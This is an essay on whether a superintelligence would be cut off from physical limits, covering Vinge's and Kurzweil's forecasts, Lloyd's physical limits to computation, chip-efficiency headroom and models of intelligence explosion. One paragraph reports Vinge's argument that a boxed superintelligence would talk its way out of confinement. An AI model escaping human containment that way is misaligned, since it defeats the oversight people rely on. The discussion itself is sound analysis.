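# Would a Technological Singularity Be Cut Off from the Physical World?

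## What Vinge and Kurzweil claimed, and what being cut off could mean

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has since attached growth curves and dates to it. Both wrote about what is now usually called superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Such an intelligence would still need something to run on and to act on. Vinge and Kurzweil differed in how they answered two separate questions: whether physics, energy and materials would still limit it, and whether it would stay in touch with the world around it.

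The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity in finite time. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay that discusses Kurzweil's forecasts, the quantity in a technological singularity is the rate of progress. But a technological singularity does not require a mathematical one. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* discusses one version, a "surge" into a posthuman era, in which the rate of change never comes near infinity.

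### Good's self-designing machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument before Vinge or Kurzweil. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

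If we accept the definition, it is hard to see how the machine could fail to design a better successor. But an explosion also depends on how much better each successor is and how long it takes to arrive, and Good's premises leave both open. The generation time is the time from one AI system to its successor. The same chain of ever better machines could produce runaway progress if generation times shrink, or very slow progress if they lengthen. Good's premises also cover only the designing, and somebody still has to make the parts and supply the power.

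### Vinge: from trials in the world to trials in a model

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of a runaway and used an analogy with evolution to explain why he expected it to be fast. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variant by letting it live or die. In natural selection, Vinge wrote, "the world acts as its own simulator". People can simulate the world in their heads to see what would happen if they did something, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines would run such simulations much faster still. Vinge expected this change to make the new era as radically different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

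Animals evolve to avoid cliff edges because those that walk off them die. A person can imagine the fall and stay back. A machine could simulate a million falls in the same moment, but only the kinds of fall that its model of cliffs contains. At each stage, testing moves out of the world and into a model, which makes it faster but also creates the risk of detachment. Unlike a trial in the world, a simulated trial can give a wrong result if the model is wrong. The person at the cliff edge built their model from earlier experience of things falling. Vinge wrote a good deal about how fast the simulations would run but almost nothing about where their contents would come from.

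Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave these dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge saw four routes to the event: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and he based his dates mainly on hardware's steady progress over the preceding decades.

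He also described how the forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop run by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants expected hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could mean that the computers of the day were up to ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would then have some very powerful hardware but no runaway, a golden age that was also an end of progress. Vinge attributed this outcome to a shortage of design ability, not to limits on energy, raw materials or factories, none of which he estimated.

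### Kurzweil: the law of accelerating returns

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. People tend to notice such growth late. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes a lake where the lily pads double every few days. The owner sees no danger while they cover less than 1% of the water, so he goes on holiday. By the time he returns, seven doublings have multiplied the pads 128-fold and they cover the lake.

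Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology as a whole grows like this because each stage provides the tools for the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He added that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, which raises the growth rate itself. In his account, each method follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling-off as it nears its limits, and then another method takes over. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth such method in computing, expected it to reach its limits by 2019 at the latest, and thought three-dimensional circuits would follow. His evidence was a plot of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time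 he wrote.

Kurzweil set out the mathematics behind this again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the book. Let V be the power of computers per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. Suppose power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Now suppose N, the resources people devote to computing, also grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate then rises over time, and W becomes a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially.

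In his essay, Kurzweil predicted about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of the year 2000. The figure follows if the pace doubles every decade and each decade is counted at the pace it ends on: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Counting each decade at the pace it starts on halves the total, which shows how loose the unit is. His dates are much less sensitive to mistakes of that kind. Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He calculated that the date would slip by about nine years if the brain turned out to be a thousand times more complex, and by 17 if it were a million times more complex. The delays stay this short only if computing power keeps growing as he projected. He also granted that raw capacity would not be enough without the right software, which he hoped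 to get by reverse-engineering the brain.

The usual objection to extrapolating an exponential is that the growth eventually exhausts some resource, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until the food is gone. Kurzweil replied that the resources behind technological growth are "relatively unbounded", and he named two: the growing stock of tools that each stage provides for the next, and the variety of the surroundings, which keeps supplying new options. His reply covers the supply of ideas, but a growing population of computers also needs electricity and silicon, much as rabbits need food. He conceded that the capacity of matter and energy to hold intelligent processes was "a valid issue", but said it would arise within a couple of centuries, not in this one.

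Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045. By then, in a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. He forecast that AI would be able to do everything any human being can by 2029. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the 2045 date, and *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (2024), a review on the American Philosophical Association's blog, found him more confident than ever, although Penguin's summary of the book lowers the gain to a millionfold. His law of accelerating returns has become more modest. In 2001 it covered all technology and any evolutionary process. In the 2024 version, according to a review from the Cato Institute, information technologies get exponentially better and cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. An excerpt from the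 2024 book on the bookseller Ex Libris's website says that computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months, while the corresponding passage from 2005 said that computing capacity doubled roughly every year. If both figures describe the pace at the time of writing, growth has continued but its rate has stopped rising, which would fit a plain exponential better than a double one.

As of December 2026, four years remain in the window Vinge predicted. The strongest public AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved long-open problems in mathematics. AI also does a growing share of the work of improving AI, which is the loop Good described.

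### The last stage, and Kurzweil's doubt

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored. *The Six Epochs* places it first in the structure of atoms, then in DNA, then in the neural patterns of brains, and then in the designs of hardware and software. The singularity begins the fifth epoch, in which human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from the Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute as well as physics permits, until the universe's "dumb" matter has become intelligent. The 2024 book calls matter reorganised in this way "computronium".

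In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess objects that visions of this kind are metaphysical, because nobody could confirm or refute a purpose in history without standing outside history. His objection seems right about the awakening universe. But it does not apply to the 2029 and 2045 forecasts, which can be checked when those years arrive, or to the claim that physics permits far more computing than anyone does now, which can be checked by calculation.

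Kurzweil himself doubted that knowledge could become infinite. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he tried other equations for its growth. If knowledge grows in proportion to its own square, dW/dt = W², it reaches infinity at a definite date. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had published several equations that behave this way in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Kurzweil rejected them because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy", and added that the data fitted a double exponential anyway. Oddly, neither matter nor energy appears in his own equations, which include spending on computing, N, but set no cap on it. A double exponential is finite at every date but eventually passes any finite ceiling, so physical limits have to be added from outside the model. Kurzweil adds one in the book's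 *Epilogue* (2005), where he puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second.

### Three senses of "cut off"

To say that a superintelligence would be cut off from the physical world can mean at least three things.

A singularity could be **exempt from physical law**. A computer on Earth that sent a question to a probe near Mars and got the answer one second later would be exempt in this sense, since light needs at least three minutes each way. Good made no such claim, and neither did Vinge, who allowed his immortals to live only as long as they could make the universe last. Kurzweil comes closest, in a section of his 2001 essay titled "Why Intelligence is More Powerful than Physics", but there he writes that smart matter "still nominally follows the laws of physics" and then narrows his claim from physics to cosmology. He calls any way around the speed of light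 highly speculative, and expects a great enough intelligence to use one if it exists. In the *Epilogue* he treats other universes similarly, writing that an intelligence that could create and settle them might exceed any finite level. If physics contains no such loophole, Kurzweil's superintelligence stays within the limits.

A singularity could be **independent of material supply**, meaning that it would obey every law of physics but no longer be limited by energy, matter or building time. For example, an intelligence might design a new chip on Monday and have a billion of them running on Tuesday, with no new factory or power station. Good and Vinge come close to this idea, mostly by leaving out the steps between designing the next machine and having it. Kurzweil asserts something close to it when he writes of "relatively unbounded" resources, and when he forecasts in *The Six Epochs* that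 nanotechnology, manufacturing at the scale of molecules, would in the 2020s make almost any physical product "from inexpensive raw materials and information". That forecast still requires raw materials, and three years of the decade remain.

It could also be **isolated from the world**, having lost touch with what it acts on through missing knowledge, a difference in speed or failed communication. A brilliant planner who directs a city's traffic from a ten-year-old map is isolated in this sense, and may send lorries towards a bridge that no longer exists, even though the planner still obeys physics and pays for electricity. Isolation is a defect, whereas the other two senses describe powers, and people who call a superintelligence "detached" may mean either. This sense includes the charge that machine intelligence would form a layer apart from nature, as well as the older idea, from the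 Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, of a layer of thought surrounding the Earth.

Vinge gave the clearest example of isolation by speed while arguing about whether people could keep a superintelligence locked up. He asked readers to imagine a prisoner confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. A question that took the masters one minute to ask would take almost two years to arrive. Vinge concluded that the prisoner would talk its way out, so he did not expect deliberate isolation to last. He did expect another kind of distance, because superhuman minds would exchange thoughts with each other much faster than speech allows, and a mind that had grown for long enough might have little fellow-feeling left for the person it once was.

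Kurzweil expected the reverse, at least for people who accept the merger. If human brains join the machines, only people who decline to merge will be cut off from them. He also thought that a mind needs a body, and that one without "will quickly get depressed". Yet in the same essay he predicts that most human experience will move from "real reality" into virtual reality, and many of the bodies he has in mind are virtual. People and machines might then be in full contact with each other but have less contact with the physical world.

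## Lloyd's one-kilogram computer: how much computation physics allows

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated the kind of physical limit that Kurzweil's equations leave out. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), he asked how much computing one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could do if it ran as fast as physics permits. He called this machine the "ultimate laptop". He derived the answer, about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, from a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light, so it doesn't depend on how engineers build future computers. The number is enormous but finite, so an intelligence running on such a machine would still be subject to physical law.

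### Energy limits speed

A computer works by moving from one state to another, for example by flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Two quantum states are fully distinct, or orthogonal, only if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, therefore treat a move to an orthogonal state as the elementary step of a computation.

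How soon a system can make that move depends on its energy. In quantum theory, a component with energy Eₙ oscillates at a rate Eₙ/ħ, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If all the components have the same energy, they oscillate in step and the system never changes state. To reach a new state, it needs components with different energies, which drift out of step, and higher energies let them drift faster. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least a time t = πħ/2E to reach an orthogonal state.

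The proof takes only a few lines, which *Spacetime foam* (2008) sets out:

1. Let pₙ be the share of the state that has energy Eₙ. The state at time t is orthogonal to the starting state only if the averages of cos(Eₙt/ħ) and sin(Eₙt/ħ), weighted by pₙ, are both zero.
2. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).
3. Put x = Eₙt/ħ and average over all the components. The cosine and sine terms vanish, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, or t ≥ πħ/2E.

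A system can therefore make at most 2E/πħ such moves a second. Lloyd put in all the energy that a kilogram contains, using E = mc²:

E = 1 kg × (3.00 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules

2E/πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second

Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total speed. If a thousand logic gates share the energy, each runs a thousand times slower than a single gate with all of it. Lloyd adds that operations that cycle through many states run at half the rate, a small correction on this scale. Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962, usually written mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's figure is four times higher and rests on the theorem instead.

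However, the theorem limits how fast a system can reach orthogonal states, and a computation may not need a new orthogonal state for each step. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that runs through any number of logic gates while passing through only about three orthogonal states. Its internal clock is a wave spread over many steps, so the machine's successive states overlap. The whole computation takes about as long as the minimum time to flip one bit. But the clock needs an extra quantum bit for every gate, so a longer computation needs a bigger machine. Jordan concluded that a speed limit also requires limits on how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals can cross it. Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ is therefore a good estimate for machines that step through distinct states, but energy alone does not impose that limit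 on every possible design.

### Entropy limits memory

A memory of m bits has 2ᵐ possible states, so a system with N distinguishable states can hold log₂N bits. The system's entropy is S = k ln N, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The most information it can hold is therefore its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Lloyd estimated this maximum by imagining that all the laptop's energy had become light filling the litre. He got about 2 × 10³¹ bits, compared with about 10¹⁰ bits for laptops of the time.

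Jacob Bekenstein had found a more general bound. The entropy of anything with energy E that fits within a radius R is at most 2πkRE/ħc. For a kilogram ten centimetres across, this allows about 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate for light. A black hole reaches the bound exactly, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

### Why the machine would be a fireball

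Nearly all of an ordinary computer's energy stays in the mass of its atoms, and the computer uses only a minute fraction for logic. Lloyd's laptop has to convert all of its matter into energy. Its memory would then be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion or a small piece of the Big Bang.

Even a perfect container would not make the computer usable, because the computer would make errors. To correct them, it would have to send the faulty bits out as heat radiation, and a surface of that size and temperature can radiate only a limited number of bits per second. Lloyd calculated that the laptop could tolerate fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

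Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stays solid, which has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This is a better guide to what a real machine might approach, although getting information in and out would be hard. Reading 10²³ bits through a connection that carries 10¹² bits a second would take thousands of years.

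### The speed of light

The parts of a computer have to exchange results, and no signal travels faster than light. A signal needs about a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's laptop, and each bit could flip roughly ten billion times in that time, so the parts would have to work separately most of the time. That suits a problem that splits into many independent pieces, but not one where each step depends on the result of the one before.

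Signals take less time to cross a smaller computer. Lloyd considered the extreme case, a one-kilogram black hole, where a signal travels around the hole in about the time one bit takes to flip. The hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and Lloyd left open whether anyone could program it even in principle.

Delays are longer in a larger machine. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100 AI chip (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). It would take 42 milliseconds, or nearly 80 million of those cycles, to pass straight through a computer the size of the Earth. Such a computer could have a huge total capacity, but data from one side would be at least 42 milliseconds old when it reached the other.

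### The Landauer limit and reversible computing

Present-day computers turn most of the energy they use into heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out how much of this heat is unavoidable. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. The laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one, so the information about the bit's earlier value must pass into its surroundings, usually into the random motion of nearby molecules. This releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, known as the Landauer limit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit.

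Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so three different pairs of inputs all give 0, and you can't tell from a 0 which pair went in. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two alone and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and the gate has erased nothing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps, so in principle its logic need not produce any heat.

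Reversible computing takes extra memory and time, because the machine has to store leftover bits and then run parts of the calculation backwards to clear them. Its circuits must also recover electrical energy that an ordinary chip loses at each switch, and Ho and colleagues expect this to require a substantial redesign. No design can eliminate the heat released by correcting errors. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, explain that a machine corrects an error by pushing random information into its surroundings, which releases the heat set by the Landauer limit for each bit. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the machine must get rid of about ε log₂(1/ε) bits per step, so the total heat grows with the length of the computation. With one error in a million steps, the heat per step would be roughly a fifty-thousandth of the Landauer limit.

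### How many doublings are left

NVIDIA announced its Rubin chip in January 2026. It rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips at 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second for training AI models with 4-bit numbers. Dividing the site's total power by its speed gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, which is 25 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. This comparison overstates the gap between the chips and the physical limit, because a single multiplication erases many bits.

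Ho and colleagues estimated how much more energy-efficient present chip technology could get without reversible logic. They assumed that multiplying two 4-bit numbers requires switching at least 30 transistors. A transistor running at the Landauer limit would make too many errors, so they allowed ten to a hundred times more energy. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, and the charge needed per centimetre of wire at a given voltage has hardly fallen as chips have shrunk. They estimated a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way.

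Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that energy efficiency doubles every two years. The table uses that pace for all four limits. For the two speed limits, the starting point is a single chip that performs 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). The table assumes that this chip weighs about a kilogram. If that weight is wrong by a factor of ten, the number of doublings changes by only about three.

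| Limit | Room above a 2026 chip | Doublings left | Years at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: present chip technology (Ho and colleagues) | 340 times | 8 | 17 |
| Energy: Landauer limit, with 30 bits erased per operation | 800,000 times | 20 | 39 |
| Speed: a kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 2 × 10²³ times | 77 | 155 |
| Speed: the ultimate laptop (Lloyd) | 10³⁴ times | 113 | 226 |

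Present chip technology would therefore stop becoming more energy-efficient around 2043, give or take five years, which is close to Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Growth beyond that point would need a new kind of chip, as Kurzweil assumes when he describes progress as a succession of S-curves. Lloyd similarly extrapolated from the computers of 2000 and estimated that it would take 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop, but he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last.

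### Kurzweil's reply on resources

Kurzweil used similar calculations to answer what he called the "criticism from Malthus", the objection that exponential growth runs out of resources. His reply is in the ninth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, reprinted in part in Alan D. Thompson's *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. Kurzweil wrote that there are limits, "but they're not very limiting". He argued that handling one bit takes so little matter and energy that the growth of computing will end only after the changes he predicts. He estimated that a kilogram of cold matter could perform 10⁴² calculations a second, about 10¹⁶ times the power of all living biological brains.

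Kurzweil's figure is a hundred times Lloyd's because he assumed about a hundred bits per atom, where Lloyd assumed one. More importantly, it depends entirely on reversible logic. If each of its 10⁴² operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10²¹ watts, more than 10,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurzweil granted that the machine would still need energy to correct errors and send out results. At this speed, the error rate would determine whether anyone could build it, because to give off no more heat than a one-kilowatt heater, it could make only about one error in every 10²⁰ operations.

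Kurzweil's forecast for this century has the same problem. In his 2001 essay, he expected machine intelligence to be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence" by 2100. Even if he meant one person's intelligence, his own figure for the brain makes that 2 × 10⁴⁰ calculations a second. Machines that erased one bit per calculation would need more than 300 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unless reversible computing works very well by then, his own numbers contradict his claim that the capacity of matter and energy would not become an issue in this century.

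### Do distant limits matter?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, made a more careful version of the argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They asked whether AI that can replace human workers would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and considered the objection that physical limits would prevent it. They estimated that physics would permit about 10⁴⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations) a year on Earth. If simulating a worker takes 10²³ FLOP a year, that is enough for 10¹⁷ workers, over ten million times the number of people alive. They concluded that the limits are too far away to block such growth this century.

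The estimate is physically sound, but it assumes machines far more efficient than any that exist now. On Rubin chips, 10⁴⁰ operations a year would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues give for present technology, it would still take around 40% of that sunlight. The power needed would fall to roughly what the world uses today only near the Landauer limit.

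The workforce also has less room to grow if workers need anything besides computing. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that if each worker also used as much energy as a person does now, the workforce could grow only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. At 30% a year, an economy grows that much in 26 to 35 years, and even ten-million-fold growth would take only 61 years.

Computing is growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. One 100-megawatt Rubin site running all year performs about 4 × 10²⁸ operations, so 10⁴⁰ is more than 200 billion times as many. At the present pace, growth by that factor would take only 38 doublings, or 28 years, and less time if the count starts from all the world's chips.

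Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion still holds, because they claimed only that physical limits would not stop explosive growth from starting. They agreed that some limit must eventually stop that growth, and treated shortages of land, energy and capital as a separate and more serious objection. Their conclusion does not imply that growth could continue indefinitely, or that no other limit will stop it before the physical ones do.

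Extra speed also helps little with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. Suppose a machine has to find the one correct setting of a row of on/off switches by trying them all. Each extra switch doubles the work. If every operation tested one setting, a Rubin chip could get through a row of 80 switches in a year, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could get through 193. All the speed that physics seems to allow beyond a 2026 chip would add 113 switches. For a problem like this, a better method could help more than any faster computer.

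## The shrinking timetable: can progress become infinite in finite time?

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how AI research could, in theory, make infinitely many improvements in four years. Suppose AI systems take over making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, gave the same timetable in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996).

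Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can compute only at a finite speed, so progress cannot literally become infinite. But the timetable could still be right for most of the way, and computers would then approach the physical limits within a few years. Whether that could happen depends on how much each improvement shortens the wait for the next one.

### The standard model

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion reduce to one equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r describes how strongly capability feeds back into further progress.

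- If r = 0, capability has no effect on the pace, and A grows in a straight line.
- If r is between 0 and 1, a more capable AI makes faster progress, but with diminishing returns. A grows faster than a straight line and slower than an exponential.
- If r = 1, doubling A doubles the pace, and A grows exponentially.
- If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the pace. A follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity.

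For r above 1, the equation gives that date as t* = A₀¹⁻ʳ / k(r − 1), where A₀ is the starting capability. With r = 2, A₀ = 1 and k = ¼ per year, the solution is A = 4/(4 − t). It equals 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, matching Solomonoff's timetable. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, proved a more general version. If A grows at least as fast as the equation gives for some r above 1, it becomes infinite no later than t*. If r is 1 or less and k stays bounded, A stays finite at every finite time.

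An r only slightly above 1 makes a singularity certain in the model but very distant. If A starts out doubling about every two years and r = 1.01, A takes nearly 290 years to become infinite.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains how economists arrive at a value for r. Their models of research include two kinds of diminishing returns. Twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work, so the models raise research effort to a power λ of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which slows progress by a factor A^β. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently they use those chips, then doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, and the equation becomes the standard one with r = 1 + λ − β. A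 singularity therefore requires λ to be greater than β, which means that doubling the research effort has to more than double A before progress slows to its old pace.

As Ord notes, this is strictly a model of growing efficiency. It describes an ever larger workforce of AI researchers, none of whom has to be cleverer than the first.

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but only because the model assumes a power law. If instead dA/dt = A log A, A grows as a double exponential, the curve Kurzweil preferred, and stays finite at every date. In general, if dA/dt = f(A), each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), and there is a singularity only if these times, added up from A₀ to infinity, have a finite total.

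### Improvement comes in rounds

Somebody has to design, train and test a better AI system before it can help build its successor. A differential equation leaves out this delay by treating every gain as if it immediately sped up the next one. Ord compares AI research to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross the gap. The steps in AI research may last months or years.

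If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, there can be no singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be very fast. If all rounds take the same time and each adds A² to A, A grows double exponentially, whereas the same rule would give a singularity in the standard model.

So a singularity needs the generation time to shrink towards zero, and to do so fast enough. Write Tₙ for the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. Ord's theorem says that A reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if:

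1. the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
2. the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

The proof has three cases. If the first sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the second sum is finite, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If the first sum is finite and the second is infinite, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before then.

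Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if A multiplies by 2ᴬ each round. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the rounds take about a hundred years in total, and A reaches infinity at the end of them. Moravec had found much the same threshold for faster computers. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the total time is infinite, but if it is n² times as fast, the total is finite.

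This also explains why a falling doubling time is not enough to make A infinite in finite time. If each round still takes three months but multiplies A by more than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero, but A is still finite at every date.

### What a three-month floor does to the timetable

If each new generation needs at least three months for training and testing, however fast its designers think, then Solomonoff's rounds last 2, 1, ½, ¼, ¼ years and so on, with one doubling in each.

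| Years since the start | Gain in speed, no floor | Gain in speed, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times |
| 6 | – | 8,192 times |

From the fourth year on, speed grows 16-fold every year, an increase that used to take eight years. The floor therefore removes the singularity but still leaves extremely fast progress. The rate depends heavily on the length of the floor. With a floor of one year, speed would grow only 8-fold in the first four years and then double once a year.

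Growth of 16-fold a year can't last long either. If each doubling of speed required doubling energy efficiency, the eight doublings that present chip technology has left would run out in under five years.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops through which AI could improve AI vary widely in length. Designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that feeds it tasks and tools, in seconds. But the shortest loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing the model inside will probably soon run out of useful changes.

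If the generation time does hit a floor while each round still multiplies A by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to have these phases:

1. At first people do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds stop getting shorter, and A grows exponentially at a much higher, machine-driven rate.
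4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Several limits could stop an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and could not predict a chaotic system for long. The solar system has only one star to supply power. The best possible silicon chips and neural networks may fall far short of what physics permits. Training data contains little about skills that people never put into words. Some weakness in the AI that started the process might also stall it before it reaches any of these limits. An explosion could therefore end well short of the greatest possible intelligence, and two explosions could end at different levels.

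Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects a quantity to reach infinity. Researchers use a hyperbola because it might describe part of the growth better than an exponential does. He also doesn't treat the absence of a singularity as reassuring. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before, and people would have a tenth of the time to respond.

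### Three loops with different delays

The delays depend on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, 2025) separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods and other programs for existing chips. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

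They estimated how far each loop could go in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. They also gave rough odds that progress would speed up once AI had taken over all the work. In the table, the odds for each loop assume that the loops above it are running too.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth from this loop |
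|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new leading model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip design | many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 75% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 90% | 10⁵ times, with energy collected on Earth |

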